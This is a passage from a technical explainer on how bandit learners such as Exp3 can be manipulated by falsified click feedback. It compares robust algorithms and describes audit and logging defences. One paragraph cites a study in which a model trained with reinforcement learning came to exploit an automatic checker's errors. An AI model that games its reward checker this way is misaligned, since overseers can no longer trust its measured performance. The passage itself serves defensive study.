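The term ln K/η again reflects slow movement. The other two terms come mainly from the difference between true and reported losses. Hiding an arm's losses hurts the learner only to the extent that it plays that arm, so each arm can cause hidden damage of at most C times its highest selection probability during the run. Sima and colleagues show that these highest probabilities add up to at most about ln K + ηC. A larger learning rate lets more arms become the learner's most likely choice at some point in the run, and the attacker can exploit each of them.

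Choosing η = 1/C makes the whole bound of order C ln K, which is the best possible. The next table shows the bound's three terms for two arms and C = 1,000, without the unknown constants.

| Learning rate | ln K/η | ηC² | C ln K | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1,000,000 | 693 | 1,000,694 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1,000 | 693 | **2,386** |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 100 | 693 | 7,724 |

Setting the learning rate too high does much more harm here than setting it too low. The lemma for Exp3 also supports this, since it guarantees a flawless arm a share of plays only while ηC is below 1/K.

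If even the best arm has a true loss L, the term ηC² becomes ηC(C + L). The best rate is then √(ln K/(C(C + L))), which falls as L grows.

All of this requires knowing C. A learner that doesn't know C could instead lower the rate as the observed losses accumulate, but Sima and colleagues prove that this can do worse. For any exponent β between 1 and 3/2, they construct losses on which such a learner loses at least order C^β, provided the number of arms is large enough relative to C. The theorem is stated for any adaptive rate, but the proof applies the rate to each loss in turn, so it doesn't settle what happens when the learner applies an adaptive rate to the total loss.

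Restarting the algorithm avoids the problem. The learner starts with a guess of 1 for C and sets the rate to 1 divided by the guess. It tracks each arm's total observed loss. Since one arm has no true loss, the smallest total can't exceed C. Whenever the smallest total reaches twice the current guess, the learner makes that total the new guess, lowers the rate to match and resets all weights to 1, so old false reports no longer influence the weights. The guess at least doubles each time, so a budget of 1,000 causes at most nine restarts. The total loss is of order C ln C ln K, and Sima and colleagues suspect that the extra factor of ln C comes from their proof rather than the method.

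One experiment compared three versions of the algorithm on the losses constructed for the theorem, with 16 to 4,096 arms and 20,000 rounds. Doubling C multiplied the learner's loss by about 2.1 with a constant rate tuned to the true C, 2.0 with restarts and 2.7 with an adaptive rate. These losses were designed to defeat adaptive rates, so the test doesn't show how large the difference would be under a less specific attack.

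An Exp3 learner can't adopt the rate 1/C or the restarts unchanged. A false loss of 1 adds 1 to an arm's total when every loss is visible, but 1/p under bandit feedback, where p is the probability of playing that arm. The restart rule also depends on the smallest observed total among all arms, and Exp3 has only noisy estimates of these totals. One hidden click on a rarely played arm can raise that arm's estimate by thousands, so the estimated minimum may be well above what the attacker's budget could account for.

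## Choosing a modified algorithm

Lowering the learning rate means an attacker must falsify losses by more to succeed, but Exp3 still divides each reported loss by the probability of selecting that arm, which magnifies false reports. Several published algorithms instead change the loss estimates or the selection probabilities. The protection these changes can provide depends on how much regret the operator accepts when no losses are falsified.

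### Why √T regret leaves an opening

Yang and colleagues prove that a strong attacker can force high regret on any algorithm that, like Exp3, does not account for an attacker and has expected regret of order √T on every two-armed problem. For any β between 0 and 1/8, an attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2+2β) can drive the regret to order T^(1−β) with high probability. With β = 0.1 and a million rounds, the budget is about 15,800 and the regret about 251,000, ignoring constants.

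A short calculation gives the same exponents. Suppose the two arms' average losses differ by T^(−β), so always playing the worse arm gives a regret of T^(1−β). The attacker makes the better arm look worse than the other by the same margin. The regret guarantee then limits the better arm to about √T/T^(−β) = T^(1/2+β) plays on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a run exceeds this average by a factor of T^β is at most T^(−β). A budget of T^(1/2+2β) is therefore enough in nearly every sufficiently long run. At a million rounds and β = 0.1, T^(−β) is 25%, so this argument guarantees a high probability of success only for much longer runs.

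Wang and colleagues' algorithm faces a strong attacker without knowing the budget C, and has regret of order √(KT) + KC², apart from logarithmic factors, when the true losses are random. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' limit because KC² grows so quickly. It reaches T when C is √(T/K), or about 707 for two arms and a million rounds, while the attacker in Yang and colleagues' result has a budget above √T, or 1,000.

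| Strong budget C | Corruption term if the learner knows C (KC) | Corruption term if it doesn't (KC²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 300 | 600 | 180,000 |
| 707 | 1,414 | **1,000,000** |

Yang and colleagues left open whether a learner must know the budget to keep its regret per round shrinking towards zero. For random losses, the learner doesn't need to know the budget, provided it stays well below √T.

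*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) finds the same threshold in linear bandits. Its bound for an unknown budget becomes uninformative when C reaches order √T. Its lower bound shows that no algorithm with the best possible order of regret without corruption can do better at that level of corruption, apart from logarithmic factors. An operator who wants protection against larger budgets must therefore accept more regret under honest feedback.

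### Raising the exploration floor

The simplest change is to increase γ, the share of rounds in which the algorithm draws uniformly at random. The value recommended for the original reward form, about 0.0009 for a million visitors, is too small to offer much protection.

The bound on true regret contains every change the attacker plans for the best arm, but a strong attacker pays only when the learner draws that arm. With a floor, that happens with probability at least γ/K, so the planned changes can add up to at most KC/γ on average. For the loss form with a floor, the bound becomes

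R ≤ √(2TK ln K) + γT(1 − 1/K) + C + KC/γ.

The second term is the regret added by the uniform draws. With two products, a million visitors and a strong budget of 500, the best choice is γ = 0.045. The two terms containing γ are then about 22,400 each, and the whole bound is about 46,900. Without an attack, the bound is about 24,000, compared with 1,665 for ordinary Exp3. In the shop, where B's click rate is 0.4 below A's, the uniform draws reduce the number of clicks by about 8,900.

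With the best γ, the corruption part of the bound is of order √(KCT). For random losses and a known budget, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues achieves the same order, apart from logarithmic factors.

A floor also guarantees each arm a minimum share of the plays, whatever losses are reported. With γ = 0.4, each of two products gets at least 20% of visitors on average. The shop loses 80,000 clicks per million visitors this way when the click rates are 50% and 10%, but only 200 when they are 50% and 49.9%. The floor therefore loses few clicks when the products are nearly tied, which is also when a regret guarantee fails to protect the disfavoured seller.

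### Exp3-IX: a constant in the divisor

Exp3-IX leaves the selection probabilities alone and divides the drawn arm's loss by p + γ instead of by its selection probability p, where γ is a small positive number. This biases the loss estimates but reduces their variance, a reduction that a floor on the probabilities achieves by biasing the draws. IX stands for "implicit exploration", which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes as "merely pretending to explore". Jia, Frazier and Kallus (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference*, trace the algorithm to a 2014 paper by Kocák and colleagues. *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (2026) is a recent posting of that work.

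The table shows the effect of one hidden click when γ and the learning rate are both 0.000833, the textbook value for a million visitors.

| A's probability | Estimate, Exp3 | Estimate, Exp3-IX | Exp3 divides A's weight by | Exp3-IX divides it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19.7 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 546 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,072 | **4,100** | **2.4** |

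In Exp3-IX, the loss estimate cannot exceed 1/γ. When γ equals the learning rate, a single report can divide a weight by at most e, or about 2.7. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 per round, and a click on A is hidden when A's probability is 0.0001. This sets ordinary Exp3 back by about 20,000 rounds and Exp3-IX by about 2,100.

However, the modified estimate is too low on average. Its expected value is the loss times p/(p + γ), so at a probability of 0.001 a loss of 1 counts as only 0.55. Rarely chosen arms therefore look better than they are, and the learner abandons bad ones more slowly. Repeating the regret proof for honest losses with this estimate adds at most γTK to the bound. In the example, this doubles the bound from 1,665 to 3,330.

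The 2014 algorithm works without a known horizon. It sets both γ and the learning rate to √(ln K/(K + ΣQ)), where Q is the sum of p/(p + γ) over all arms in a round and ΣQ is the sum of Q over earlier rounds. Q is at most K, so the rate falls roughly as 1/√t. The algorithm applies the current rate to the total estimated loss, so early false reports don't count for more than later honest ones.

Operators who run a learner only once have another reason to consider Exp3-IX. *Explore no more* (2015) proves that the regret of Exp3-IX stays near the √T level in almost every run, whereas ordinary Exp3 has that guarantee only on average. People had believed that such a guarantee required explicit exploration. The paper leaves open whether a near-optimal learner has to play every arm about √T times, and notes that choosing γ may be as hard in practice as tuning earlier algorithms.

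None of this defends against a strong attacker with a large budget. Exp3-IX has √T regret on two-armed problems and does not correct for false reports, so Yang and colleagues' limit applies to it. Each additional hidden click on a rare arm can still raise that arm's estimated loss by as much as 1/γ, or about 1,200.

### ExpRb: compensation at a new low

Yang and colleagues designed ExpRb for strong attackers. It starts from the reward form of Exp3, including the floor on selection probabilities, and adds compensation to the reward of any arm whose selection probability has reached a new low. The operator supplies an assumed attack budget, Φ.

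For each arm, the algorithm keeps a low mark q, which starts at 1. When the learner draws an arm whose probability p is below its mark, the algorithm computes the compensation

b = min{Φ(1 − p/q), 1}

and uses (x + b)/p as the estimated reward, where x is the reported reward. It then lowers the mark to p or to (1 − 1/Φ)q, whichever is larger. If p is at or above the mark, b is zero and the mark stays where it is.

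Suppose Φ is 500, A's mark is 0.1, the site shows A with probability 0.0999, and the attacker hides a click. The compensation is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, so the estimated reward is 0.5/0.0999, or about 5. Without compensation, the estimate would be 0 with the click hidden and about 10 with it reported. A's mark then falls to 0.0999.

If A's probability had dropped straight to 0.09, the formula would give b = 50. The algorithm limits b to 1 because one false report can't hide a loss of more than 1. The mark then falls only to 0.0998, so the algorithm also adds compensation the next times it shows A. If A's probability stayed at 0.09, the mark would reach it after about 53 showings.

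When b is below its limit of 1, the amount added to the estimated reward is b/p = Φ(1/p − 1/q). These amounts telescope as the mark falls, so an arm whose mark has gone from 1 to 0.1 has received at least 500 × (10 − 1) = 4,500 in total. An attacker who hid 500 clicks while A's probability was 0.1 or more could have withheld at most 500/0.1 = 5,000 from A's estimated reward. The compensation therefore offsets nearly all of the damage, even if the attacker saved the whole budget for when A's probability was lowest.

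With Φ equal to the attacker's budget C, the regret is of order

√(KT log K) + KC log T.

The guarantee holds only if Φ is at least as large as the real budget.

Setting Φ high hurts performance because the algorithm compensates bad arms as well as those harmed by false reports. It can't distinguish whether false reports or genuine lack of interest lowered an arm's probability. Yang and colleagues prove that the total compensation is at most ΦK log(K/γ). With two products, Φ = 500 and γ = 0.0009, that limit is about 7,700 over a million visitors, and most of the compensation may go to a product that few visitors want.

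For a strong budget C of 500, KC log T is about 13,800, well below the 46,900 from raising the floor. This comparison ignores the constants in ExpRb's bound. It reverses above a budget of about 5,000, because KC log T grows in proportion to C, while the floor's bound grows only with the square root of C.

### What the simulations of ExpRb show

Ma and Zhou attacked ExpRb in the same easier and harder cases as Exp3. The table gives their results for a million rounds.

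| Assumed budget Φ | Target's share, easier case | Total change to the losses | Target's share, harder case | Total change to the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Exp3) | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| T^0.5 = 1,000 | **98.3%** | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| T^0.7 ≈ 15,800 | **89.7%** | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| T^0.9 ≈ 251,000 | **63.2%** | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Ma and Zhou conclude that ExpRb is more robust than Exp3 but still fails to defend against the attack. In the easier case, the attack changes the losses by about 25 times as much in total against the most cautious version of ExpRb as against Exp3, so an attacker with limited means would have to stop much earlier.

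The results don't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because the attack exceeded the assumed budget in every test, by a factor of 17 in the easier case with Φ = 1,000 and by a factor of about 1.5 with Φ = 251,000. Ma and Zhou's attacker has no fixed budget, so, as they acknowledge, ExpRb doesn't directly apply as a defence. A fairer test of the theorem would stop the attacker at Φ and measure the regret that follows.

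At the largest setting, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, because KΦ log T is about 6.9 million, which is more than the number of rounds. The lower target shares don't prove that ExpRb had identified the better arm. With the full compensation of 1, an arm that never earns a reward gets the same estimate as an uncompensated arm that always does. When Φ is 251,000, an arm's mark needs about 174,000 draws to fall from 1 to 0.5, so compensation dominates a large part of the run. A target share of 50.7% is about what choosing arms uniformly at random would produce, and in the harder case random choice would lose half a million.

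Even when the corruption stays within its budget, ExpRb guarantees only low regret, which doesn't protect the disfavoured seller when two sellers are nearly tied. Ma and Zhou describe defence against this kind of promotion as an open problem.

### Regularized Exp3 and stable shares

Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, want analysts to be able to compute ordinary confidence intervals from the data a bandit algorithm collects. This requires each arm's average selection probability to settle at a predictable value, which Exp3 doesn't guarantee. When two arms are equally good, any split between them has the same regret, and the actual split may differ from run to run. Halder and colleagues prove that no algorithm with regret of at most a constant times √T can guarantee that these averages settle.

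The modified version keeps every arm's probability p at or above a floor ε. In each round it also adds a penalty of λ(1/ε − 1/p) to every arm's estimated loss, whether or not the learner drew that arm. The penalty is zero for an arm at the floor and largest for the most probable arm, so it pulls the probabilities together. They settle where the difference in penalties balances the difference in true losses.

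The corruption result covers random losses and a weak attacker with a budget of at most KT^β, for some β below 1/2. The operator chooses β in advance and sets both ε and λ to T^(−(1/2−β))/√K. The next table applies this to the shop with a million visitors.

| β | Weak budget tolerated | ε and λ | Visitors who settle on B | Clicks lost under honest feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 0.011 | 2.7% | 10,900 |
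| 0.4 | 502 | 0.178 | 27.5% | **110,000** |

The modified algorithm's regret bound has a leading term of 2KT^(1/2+β), which is about 63,000 for β = 0.2 and more than a million for β = 0.4. Ordinary Exp3 has a bound of 2,665 against a weak budget of 500, so it is the better choice if only regret matters.

The advantage of regularized Exp3 is that an attacker within the budget can't change each arm's share of plays in a sufficiently long run. ExpRb lacks this direct guarantee against promotion, though the guarantee covers only small budgets and weak attackers. If visitors click on A 50% of the time and on B 49.9%, the settings for β = 0.2 lead to a split of about 51 to 49. The simulations in the paper's main text use honest feedback. In one of them, with three equally good arms and 100,000 rounds, each arm received about a third of the plays.

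### Di and Gu's growing radii

Di and Gu designed their method, CRW-FTRL, to handle strong attackers in linear bandits. It requires the operator to know the budget and the horizon.

The algorithm gives each arm a *radius*, a number of at least 1 that never falls. It weights its observations so that a false report of size c can shift an arm's estimated reward by at most 3c times that arm's radius, whichever arm the learner drew. A small selection probability for the drawn arm therefore no longer magnifies the error in the other arms' estimates. Since the radii never fall, the total shift to an arm's estimate over the run is at most 3C times its final radius.

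The algorithm then gives each arm a credit proportional to its radius when it computes the selection probabilities. The credit is large enough to cancel both the worst possible shift and the ordinary noise in the estimates. In the proof, the credits don't add too much regret because the radii grow only as far as the selection probabilities require.

In the ordinary bandit problem, where one product's clicks give no information about another's, the formulas simplify. The weight on a report becomes exactly 1/p again, and an arm's radius must be at least 1/p. A false report moves the drawn arm's estimate as far as it does in Exp3, so all the protection comes from the credit. The radius then works much like ExpRb's low mark, recording how low the arm's probability has been.

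For K ordinary arms, the regret is of order √(KT log K) + KC, up to logarithmic factors. This is essentially the same as for ExpRb, but the bound holds with high probability in a single run and allows the true losses to depend on earlier play, whereas Yang and colleagues assume that the environment fixes them in advance.

Di and Gu also state their bound with explicit constants, which are large. For two products, a million visitors and 95% confidence, the part of the bound that remains when C is zero is about 687,000, more than the 400,000 clicks the shop would lose by showing B to everyone. At a billion visitors, this part falls to about 3% of rounds, so at present the result matters more for very large systems and for theory than for a shop.

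No algorithm can keep its regret much below KC against a strong attacker with budget C. Suppose only one of K arms ever gets clicks, and the attacker hides them until the budget runs out, so that all the arms look alike until then. A learner that tries them evenly draws the good arm about once every K rounds. The budget therefore lasts about KC rounds, and the learner picks a bad arm in nearly all of them.

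### Matching the algorithm to the attacker

Three other methods assume that the true losses are mostly random, with a stable gap Δ between the best and second-best arms. All three also assume weak attackers, and none requires the attacker's budget as an input.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents BARBAR, which divides the run into increasingly long epochs and uses only the previous epoch's data to decide how often to play each arm. A false report therefore directly affects only the next epoch's choices, and BARBAR never eliminates an arm. However, it starts slowly. With two arms, a million rounds and 95% confidence, it plays each arm about 9,000 times in the first epoch.

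*Tsallis-INF* (2018) replaces the entropy function behind exponential weights with Tsallis entropy. As Di and Gu note, it is optimal for both random and adversarial true losses, so an operator who wrongly assumes these losses are random still has a √T-type guarantee.

Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, analyse SAMBA, which adjusts the selection probabilities directly and needs only simple arithmetic in each round. Its step size must be below Δ/(r − Δ), where r is the best arm's average reward. In the near-tie, the limit is 0.002, and an operator rarely knows the gap Δ precisely enough to set it.

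If attackers must commit to their false reports before the draw, ordinary Exp3 already limits the damage to 2C, and Tsallis-INF is a good option when click rates are fairly stable. If the attacker sees which product the site shows, ExpRb is the most practical choice, provided the operator can credibly bound the number of false reports at a few hundred. Without such a bound, or where sellers are owed a minimum share, a higher exploration floor is easier to justify because its effect on the shares doesn't depend on the attacker's budget.

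The table gives the order of each bound on true regret, without constants. C counts the largest change in each round for weak attackers and the change to the drawn arm for strong ones.

| Algorithm | True losses | Attacker | Must the operator know the budget? | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Any | Weak | No | √(KT log K) + C |
| Exp3 with a higher floor | Any | Strong | Yes, to choose γ | √(KT log K) + √(KCT) + C |
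| Exp3-IX | Any | Weak | No | √(KT log K) + C |
| ExpRb (Yang and colleagues) | Any, fixed in advance | Strong | Yes | √(KT log K) + KC log T |
| Regularized Exp3 (Halder and colleagues) | Random | Weak, C ≤ KT^β with β < 1/2 | Yes, to choose β | KT^(1/2+β), apart from logarithms |
| CRW-FTRL (Di and Gu) | Any | Strong | Yes | √(KT log K) + KC, apart from logarithms |
| Wang and colleagues, known budget | Random | Strong | Yes | K log T/Δ + KC |
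| Wang and colleagues, unknown budget | Random | Strong | No | √(KT) + KC², apart from logarithms |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | Random | Weak | No | K log² T/Δ + KC |
| Tsallis-INF | Random, one best arm | Weak | No | K log T/Δ + C |
| SAMBA (Liu, Wang and Fang) | Random, one best arm | Weak | No, but a lower limit on Δ | K log T/Δ + C/Δ |

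## Testing a learner and auditing its feedback

Most of the bounds above omit constants, and all of them describe the worst case. An operator can get more specific figures by simulating the learner, because a simulation contains the true loss of every arm in every round, which the operator cannot observe on a live site.

### A simulation that keeps both sets of losses

The test fixes the number of arms K, the horizon T, the learning rate η and the type of attacker, then compares runs with and without falsification:

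1. Generate a table of true losses for every arm in every round, for example from past click rates.
2. Choose the attacker's rule and budget. For a strong attacker, the program also notes what it would have reported for the arms that the learner didn't draw.
3. Run the site's own code twice from the same random seed, once with the true losses and once with the falsified ones.
4. Stop the attacker when its budget runs out.
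5. Record how often the learner played each arm, how much corruption the attacker spent, and the regret on both the true and the reported losses.
6. Repeat with about 1,000 different seeds.

The runs with unfalsified losses also test the code. With two products, a million visitors and the textbook learning rate, their average regret should not exceed 1,665 by more than sampling error. If it does, the code probably uses a different learning rate or a different form of Exp3.

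The next table shows why step 5 needs both regrets. In the shop, half of all visitors would click on A and a tenth on B, and the attacker hides every click on A. The figures assume that the site shows A 16,651 times in a million, the most the earlier bound allows.

| | Reported losses | True losses |
|---|---|---|
| Always showing A | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Always showing B | 900,000 | 900,000 |
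| The learner | 901,665 | 893,340 |
| Regret | **1,665** | **393,340** |

Exp3's regret guarantee applies to the reported losses whether or not they are true. Regret on the reported losses is therefore within the guarantee with or without an attack, and a low value shows only that the learner followed the reports it received.

### Why averages mislead

Exp3's bound covers only expected regret, even when every reported loss is true. Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, prove that for any sufficiently long horizon T, there is a two-armed problem on which Exp3's regret in a single run is at least T/4 with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows. With any reasonable learning rate, that probability is above 1/131 (about 0.8%). The variance of the regret is therefore of order T², the highest order possible with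 bounded losses.

In this problem, arm A has a constant loss of at most 0.5 per round in the first half of the run and no loss in the second. Arm B has no loss in the first half and a loss of 1 per round in the second. A has the lower total loss, but the learner spends the first half moving away from it.

Suppose that A's early loss is 0.5, the horizon is 10,000 rounds and the learning rate is the textbook 0.00833. Suppose also that A's selection probability has fallen to 0.0001 by round 2,000, which means its estimated total loss is 1,106 above B's. The rest of the run depends on whether the learner draws A again before round 5,000. If it does, A's estimated loss for that round is 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000.

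| | No further draw of A | One further draw of A |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 74% | 26% |
| A's estimated loss minus B's at half-time | 1,106 | 6,106 |
| Rounds B needs to catch up | 1,106 | more than the 5,000 left |
| Learner's total loss | about 1,190 | about 5,080 |
| A's total loss | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Regret in this run | −1,310 | **2,580** |

The average regret is about −300, well below the guarantee of 167, yet a quarter of the runs lose more than a quarter of the horizon. Jia and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the bound on the average because a single run can have negative regret. The learner gains on A in the first half by playing B, and usually switches back in time to keep much of that gain.

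A test with few seeds can easily miss such runs. Ten runs, the number that Ma and Zhou averaged at each horizon, have a 7% chance of including an event with a probability of 1/131. It takes 391 runs to raise that chance to 95%. The operator should therefore look at the whole distribution of regret, including the worst runs and the share of runs above T/4.

Pogodin and Lattimore's theorem also covers INF, a fixed-rate relative of Tsallis-INF. They believe, but have not proved, that it extends to adaptive learning rates. Exp3-IX, by contrast, has a guarantee that holds in nearly every run.

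### Uneven shares between equal arms

Play counts are just as easy to misread, because Exp3 needn't settle on an even split between equally good arms, as Halder and colleagues showed. Even if both products attract clicks equally well, one could get 70% of the visitors without any attack.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose visitors click on each of two products 50% of the time. While the selection probabilities are near one half, each round has a 50% chance of changing the difference between the two estimated totals by 2, with either product equally likely to benefit. The variance is 2 per round, so the standard deviation after T rounds is √(2T). Multiplying by the textbook learning rate gives a standard deviation of √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 for the logarithm of the weight ratio. A log ratio of 1.18 corresponds to selection probabilities of 76% and 24%.

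By this estimate, roughly a third of honest runs end with a probability split more uneven than 76 to 24. The horizon cancels out, so longer runs don't make such splits less common. The share of plays over the whole run varies less than the final probability, but still by many percentage points.

The operator can compare a real run with the simulations that used unfalsified feedback. A 70% share for one of two tied products is ordinary. The 99.6% share that an attacker can get for B in the earlier near-tie would be very unusual for tied products, but normal if visitors really had stopped clicking on A.

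### What the feedback can't reveal

Suppose the site's log covers a million visitors. It records clicks on a tenth of the showings of B and on none of the showings of A. Either nobody wants A and the learner was right to abandon it, or half of all visitors want A and an attacker hides every click on it. The learner receives the same reports in both cases, so no statistical test on those reports can distinguish them.

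*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general result of this kind by constructing two worlds with identical reports but opposite outcomes, so whatever succeeds in one fails in the other. A learner that does no verification chooses its policy in the same way in both worlds. If the best policy in each world succeeds 90% of the time, then in at least one world the learner has at least a 50% chance of choosing a policy that succeeds at least 40 percentage points less often than the best one. More reports don't help if they are also the same in both worlds.

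Feedback can be false even without an attacker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects a model's answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. In its experiments with a neural network, the share of accepted answers rose during training while the share of correct answers eventually fell. The training record didn't determine how the share of correct answers had changed, because several different histories fit the same record. The network ended up exploiting the checker's errors less often when audits covered more of the wrongly accepted answers from the start.

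An operator therefore needs some losses measured independently of the feedback channel. In the shop, the product page's server could record whether a visitor arrived. This would expose a hidden click, because the customer still reaches the page. It would not expose a bot that clicks on B and loads B's page, so catching fake visitors requires a different measurement, such as completed purchases.

### Learning from verified losses

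Verified losses can also guide the learner directly. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) modifies UCB, which gives rarely tried arms a bonus, for settings where the operator can verify some payoffs. Its algorithm, Secure-UCB, calculates each arm's bonus from the number of verified plays instead of all plays. Unverified reports don't shrink the bonus, so false reports alone can't make the learner confident that an arm is bad. The algorithm also uses the average of the verified payoffs to decide when to verify again. Both its regret and the number of verifications are of order log T, however much the attacker falsifies.

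Secure-UCB needs so few verifications because it is designed for arms with fixed average payoffs, so a verified click remains informative about later visitors. Exp3 is designed for losses that can change over time, so a loss verified in one round may be irrelevant in the next, and the learner has to keep verifying at a steady rate.

One simple way to do this is to update Exp3 only on verified rounds. Suppose the operator verifies each round with probability v, independently of everything else. In a verified round, the estimate for the drawn arm is its true loss divided by p × v. In all other rounds every estimate is zero. The drawn arm's estimate is then nonzero with probability p × v, so on average it equals the true loss. Repeating the earlier regret proof with this estimate multiplies the noise term by 1/v, and with the best learning rate the bound becomes

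R ≤ √(2TK ln K/v).

For two products and a million visitors, verifying 1% of rounds gives a bound of 16,651 on the true regret at a learning rate of 0.0000833. Verifying 10% lowers the bound to 5,266. Both bounds hold for an attacker with any budget, provided the attacker can't alter the verified losses. Verifying 1% requires about 10,000 checks and gives a regret bound ten times that of ordinary Exp3 under honest feedback, but it limits the shop's loss to 16,651 clicks in the attack where it would otherwise lose about 393,000.

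*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) studies several learners that share a fixed number of verifications. Each learner decides whether to verify before it receives the payoff, and the attacker may know that decision when choosing what to falsify. This knowledge does not help the attacker against the version of Exp3 just described, which ignores unverified reports. But it would let the attacker evade an audit by falsifying only the unchecked rounds. An operator who wants to detect falsification should therefore choose the rounds to check at random, after the reports have arrived.

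### Auditing 1% of the rounds

Suppose the operator checks each round independently with a probability of 1%, and a check always reveals a falsified loss. An attacker who falsifies n rounds escapes detection with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 55% for 60 rounds and 0.24% for 600.

The learning rate determines how many rounds the attacker must falsify. The table uses the minimums given earlier for driving out one of two products, assuming a million visitors and no true losses for that product. The last column shows how often the operator must check to catch at least one of these false reports with 95% probability.

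| Learning rate | Falsified rounds, at least | Chance of escaping a 1% audit, at most | Checking rate for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00833 | 60 | 55% | 4.9% |
| 0.000833 (textbook) | 600 | **0.24%** | 0.5% |
| 0.0000833 | 6,000 | practically zero | 0.05% |

A lower learning rate therefore reduces the number of checks an audit needs and increases the amount of falsification an attack needs. Over a million visitors, the three checking rates in the last column amount to about 49,000, 5,000 and 500 checks.

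The learning rate also affects whether the audit catches the attack in time. A 1% audit finds its first false report after 100 falsified rounds on average. At the textbook rate, 100 hidden clicks can't push the product's selection probability below 0.417, so the operator can usually step in before the attack does much harm. At a rate of 0.00833, about 83 hidden clicks can push the probability close to zero, so the first discovery tends to come too late.

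A uniform audit is weakest for products that the site rarely shows. Hiding one click on a product with a selection probability of 0.0001 can delay the learner by about 20,000 rounds, and a random audit of 1% of reports misses it 99% of the time. The operator can instead check every report on a product whose selection probability was below 1% when it was drawn. For each product, such draws occur in less than 1% of rounds on average, and Exp3 multiplies only these reports by more than 100.

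### When honest records disagree

A mismatch may come from a measurement error rather than a false report. A click may arrive after the learner has recorded a miss, or the server may lose an entry. Suppose 2% of honest reports disagree with the independent record. Over a million visitors, a 1% audit would check about 10,000 reports and find about 200 honest mismatches, with a standard deviation of 14. An attack with 600 false reports would add only about 6 mismatches, too few for the operator to notice in the total.

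The operator should count mismatches separately for each product and over shorter periods, which makes an attack easier to detect. Suppose every visitor would click on A and half would click on B, and the attacker hides every click on A from the start. At the textbook learning rate, the attacker hides 600 clicks within about 1,400 visitors. The audit checks about 14 of these visitors and finds about 6 mismatches, all on A, whereas honest errors would produce 0.3 on average.

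The check becomes weaker still if the operator can't verify individual visitors and can only compare click rates with those of a separate group, such as a customer panel. Suppose the true click rate is 50% and the attacker hides one click in ten, so the reported rate is 45%. With 100 panel members, the standard deviation of the panel's click rate is 5 percentage points, as large as the difference to be detected. With 400 members it is 2.5 points, so the difference is two standard deviations. Hiding one click in ten is enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied products, so a panel that is too small can miss a successful attack.

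### What to log

Audits and later investigations depend on records that the learner itself doesn't need to keep. For each round, the operator should log:

- the arm drawn and the selection probabilities of all arms at the time of the draw;
- the raw loss as first measured, with an identifier that allows someone to check it later;
- the loss that the update code received;
- the importance-weighted estimate, the learning rate and any exploration floor;
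- any restart, rescaling or reset of the weights.

The probabilities must be those at the time of the draw, because feedback is often delayed and they may change before it arrives. Suppose the site shows A when its probability is 0.05, and that probability has fallen to 0.04 by the time the missed click is reported. The correct loss estimate is 1/0.05 = 20, but code that divides by the current probability gets 1/0.04 = 25. This error can look like manipulation, and it can't be corrected later without the original probability.

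An operator who records both the raw loss and the loss the learner receives can detect any change made between those two points, but not one made before the raw loss was recorded. The operator can also replay the updates from the log, which should reproduce the probabilities exactly. A difference indicates a bug or an altered log, but a successful replay is no evidence that the losses were true.

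The draws also need to be checked against the logged probabilities. The number of times the site showed A should be close to the sum of A's logged probabilities. If those probabilities stay near 0.5 for a million visitors, the standard deviation of the difference is about 500, so a gap of several thousand means the draws didn't follow the logged probabilities.

An auditor can also calculate the learning rate from a complete log. In the first worked example, a missed click lowered A's probability from 0.5 to 0.450. The logarithm of the weight ratio fell by 0.2 and the estimated loss was 2, so the learning rate was 0.2/2 = 0.1. An outside auditor may have only the sequence of choices, without the probabilities. In *On the convergence of the MLE as an estimator*, Aubert, Lehéricy and Reynaud-Bouret (2023) study whether one can estimate Exp3's learning rate from such a sequence, in order to fit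 learning models to animals and people. They choose the rate that makes the observed choices most likely.

The method works if the learning rate is smaller for longer runs, as the textbook rate is. If the rate is the same for every run length, no method works well, because the learner soon chooses the better arm almost every time. Even when the rate is smaller for longer runs, only the early choices are useful. With two arms, a million rounds, a worst-arm loss of 1 and a learning rate known to be at most 0.001, the method uses only the first 490 choices if it requires every selection probability to stay above 1%.

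Aubert and colleagues also assume that each arm's loss never changes, so for a shop with real visitors, the estimate can be evidence for or against the learning rate stated in a log, but it can't replace the logged probabilities.
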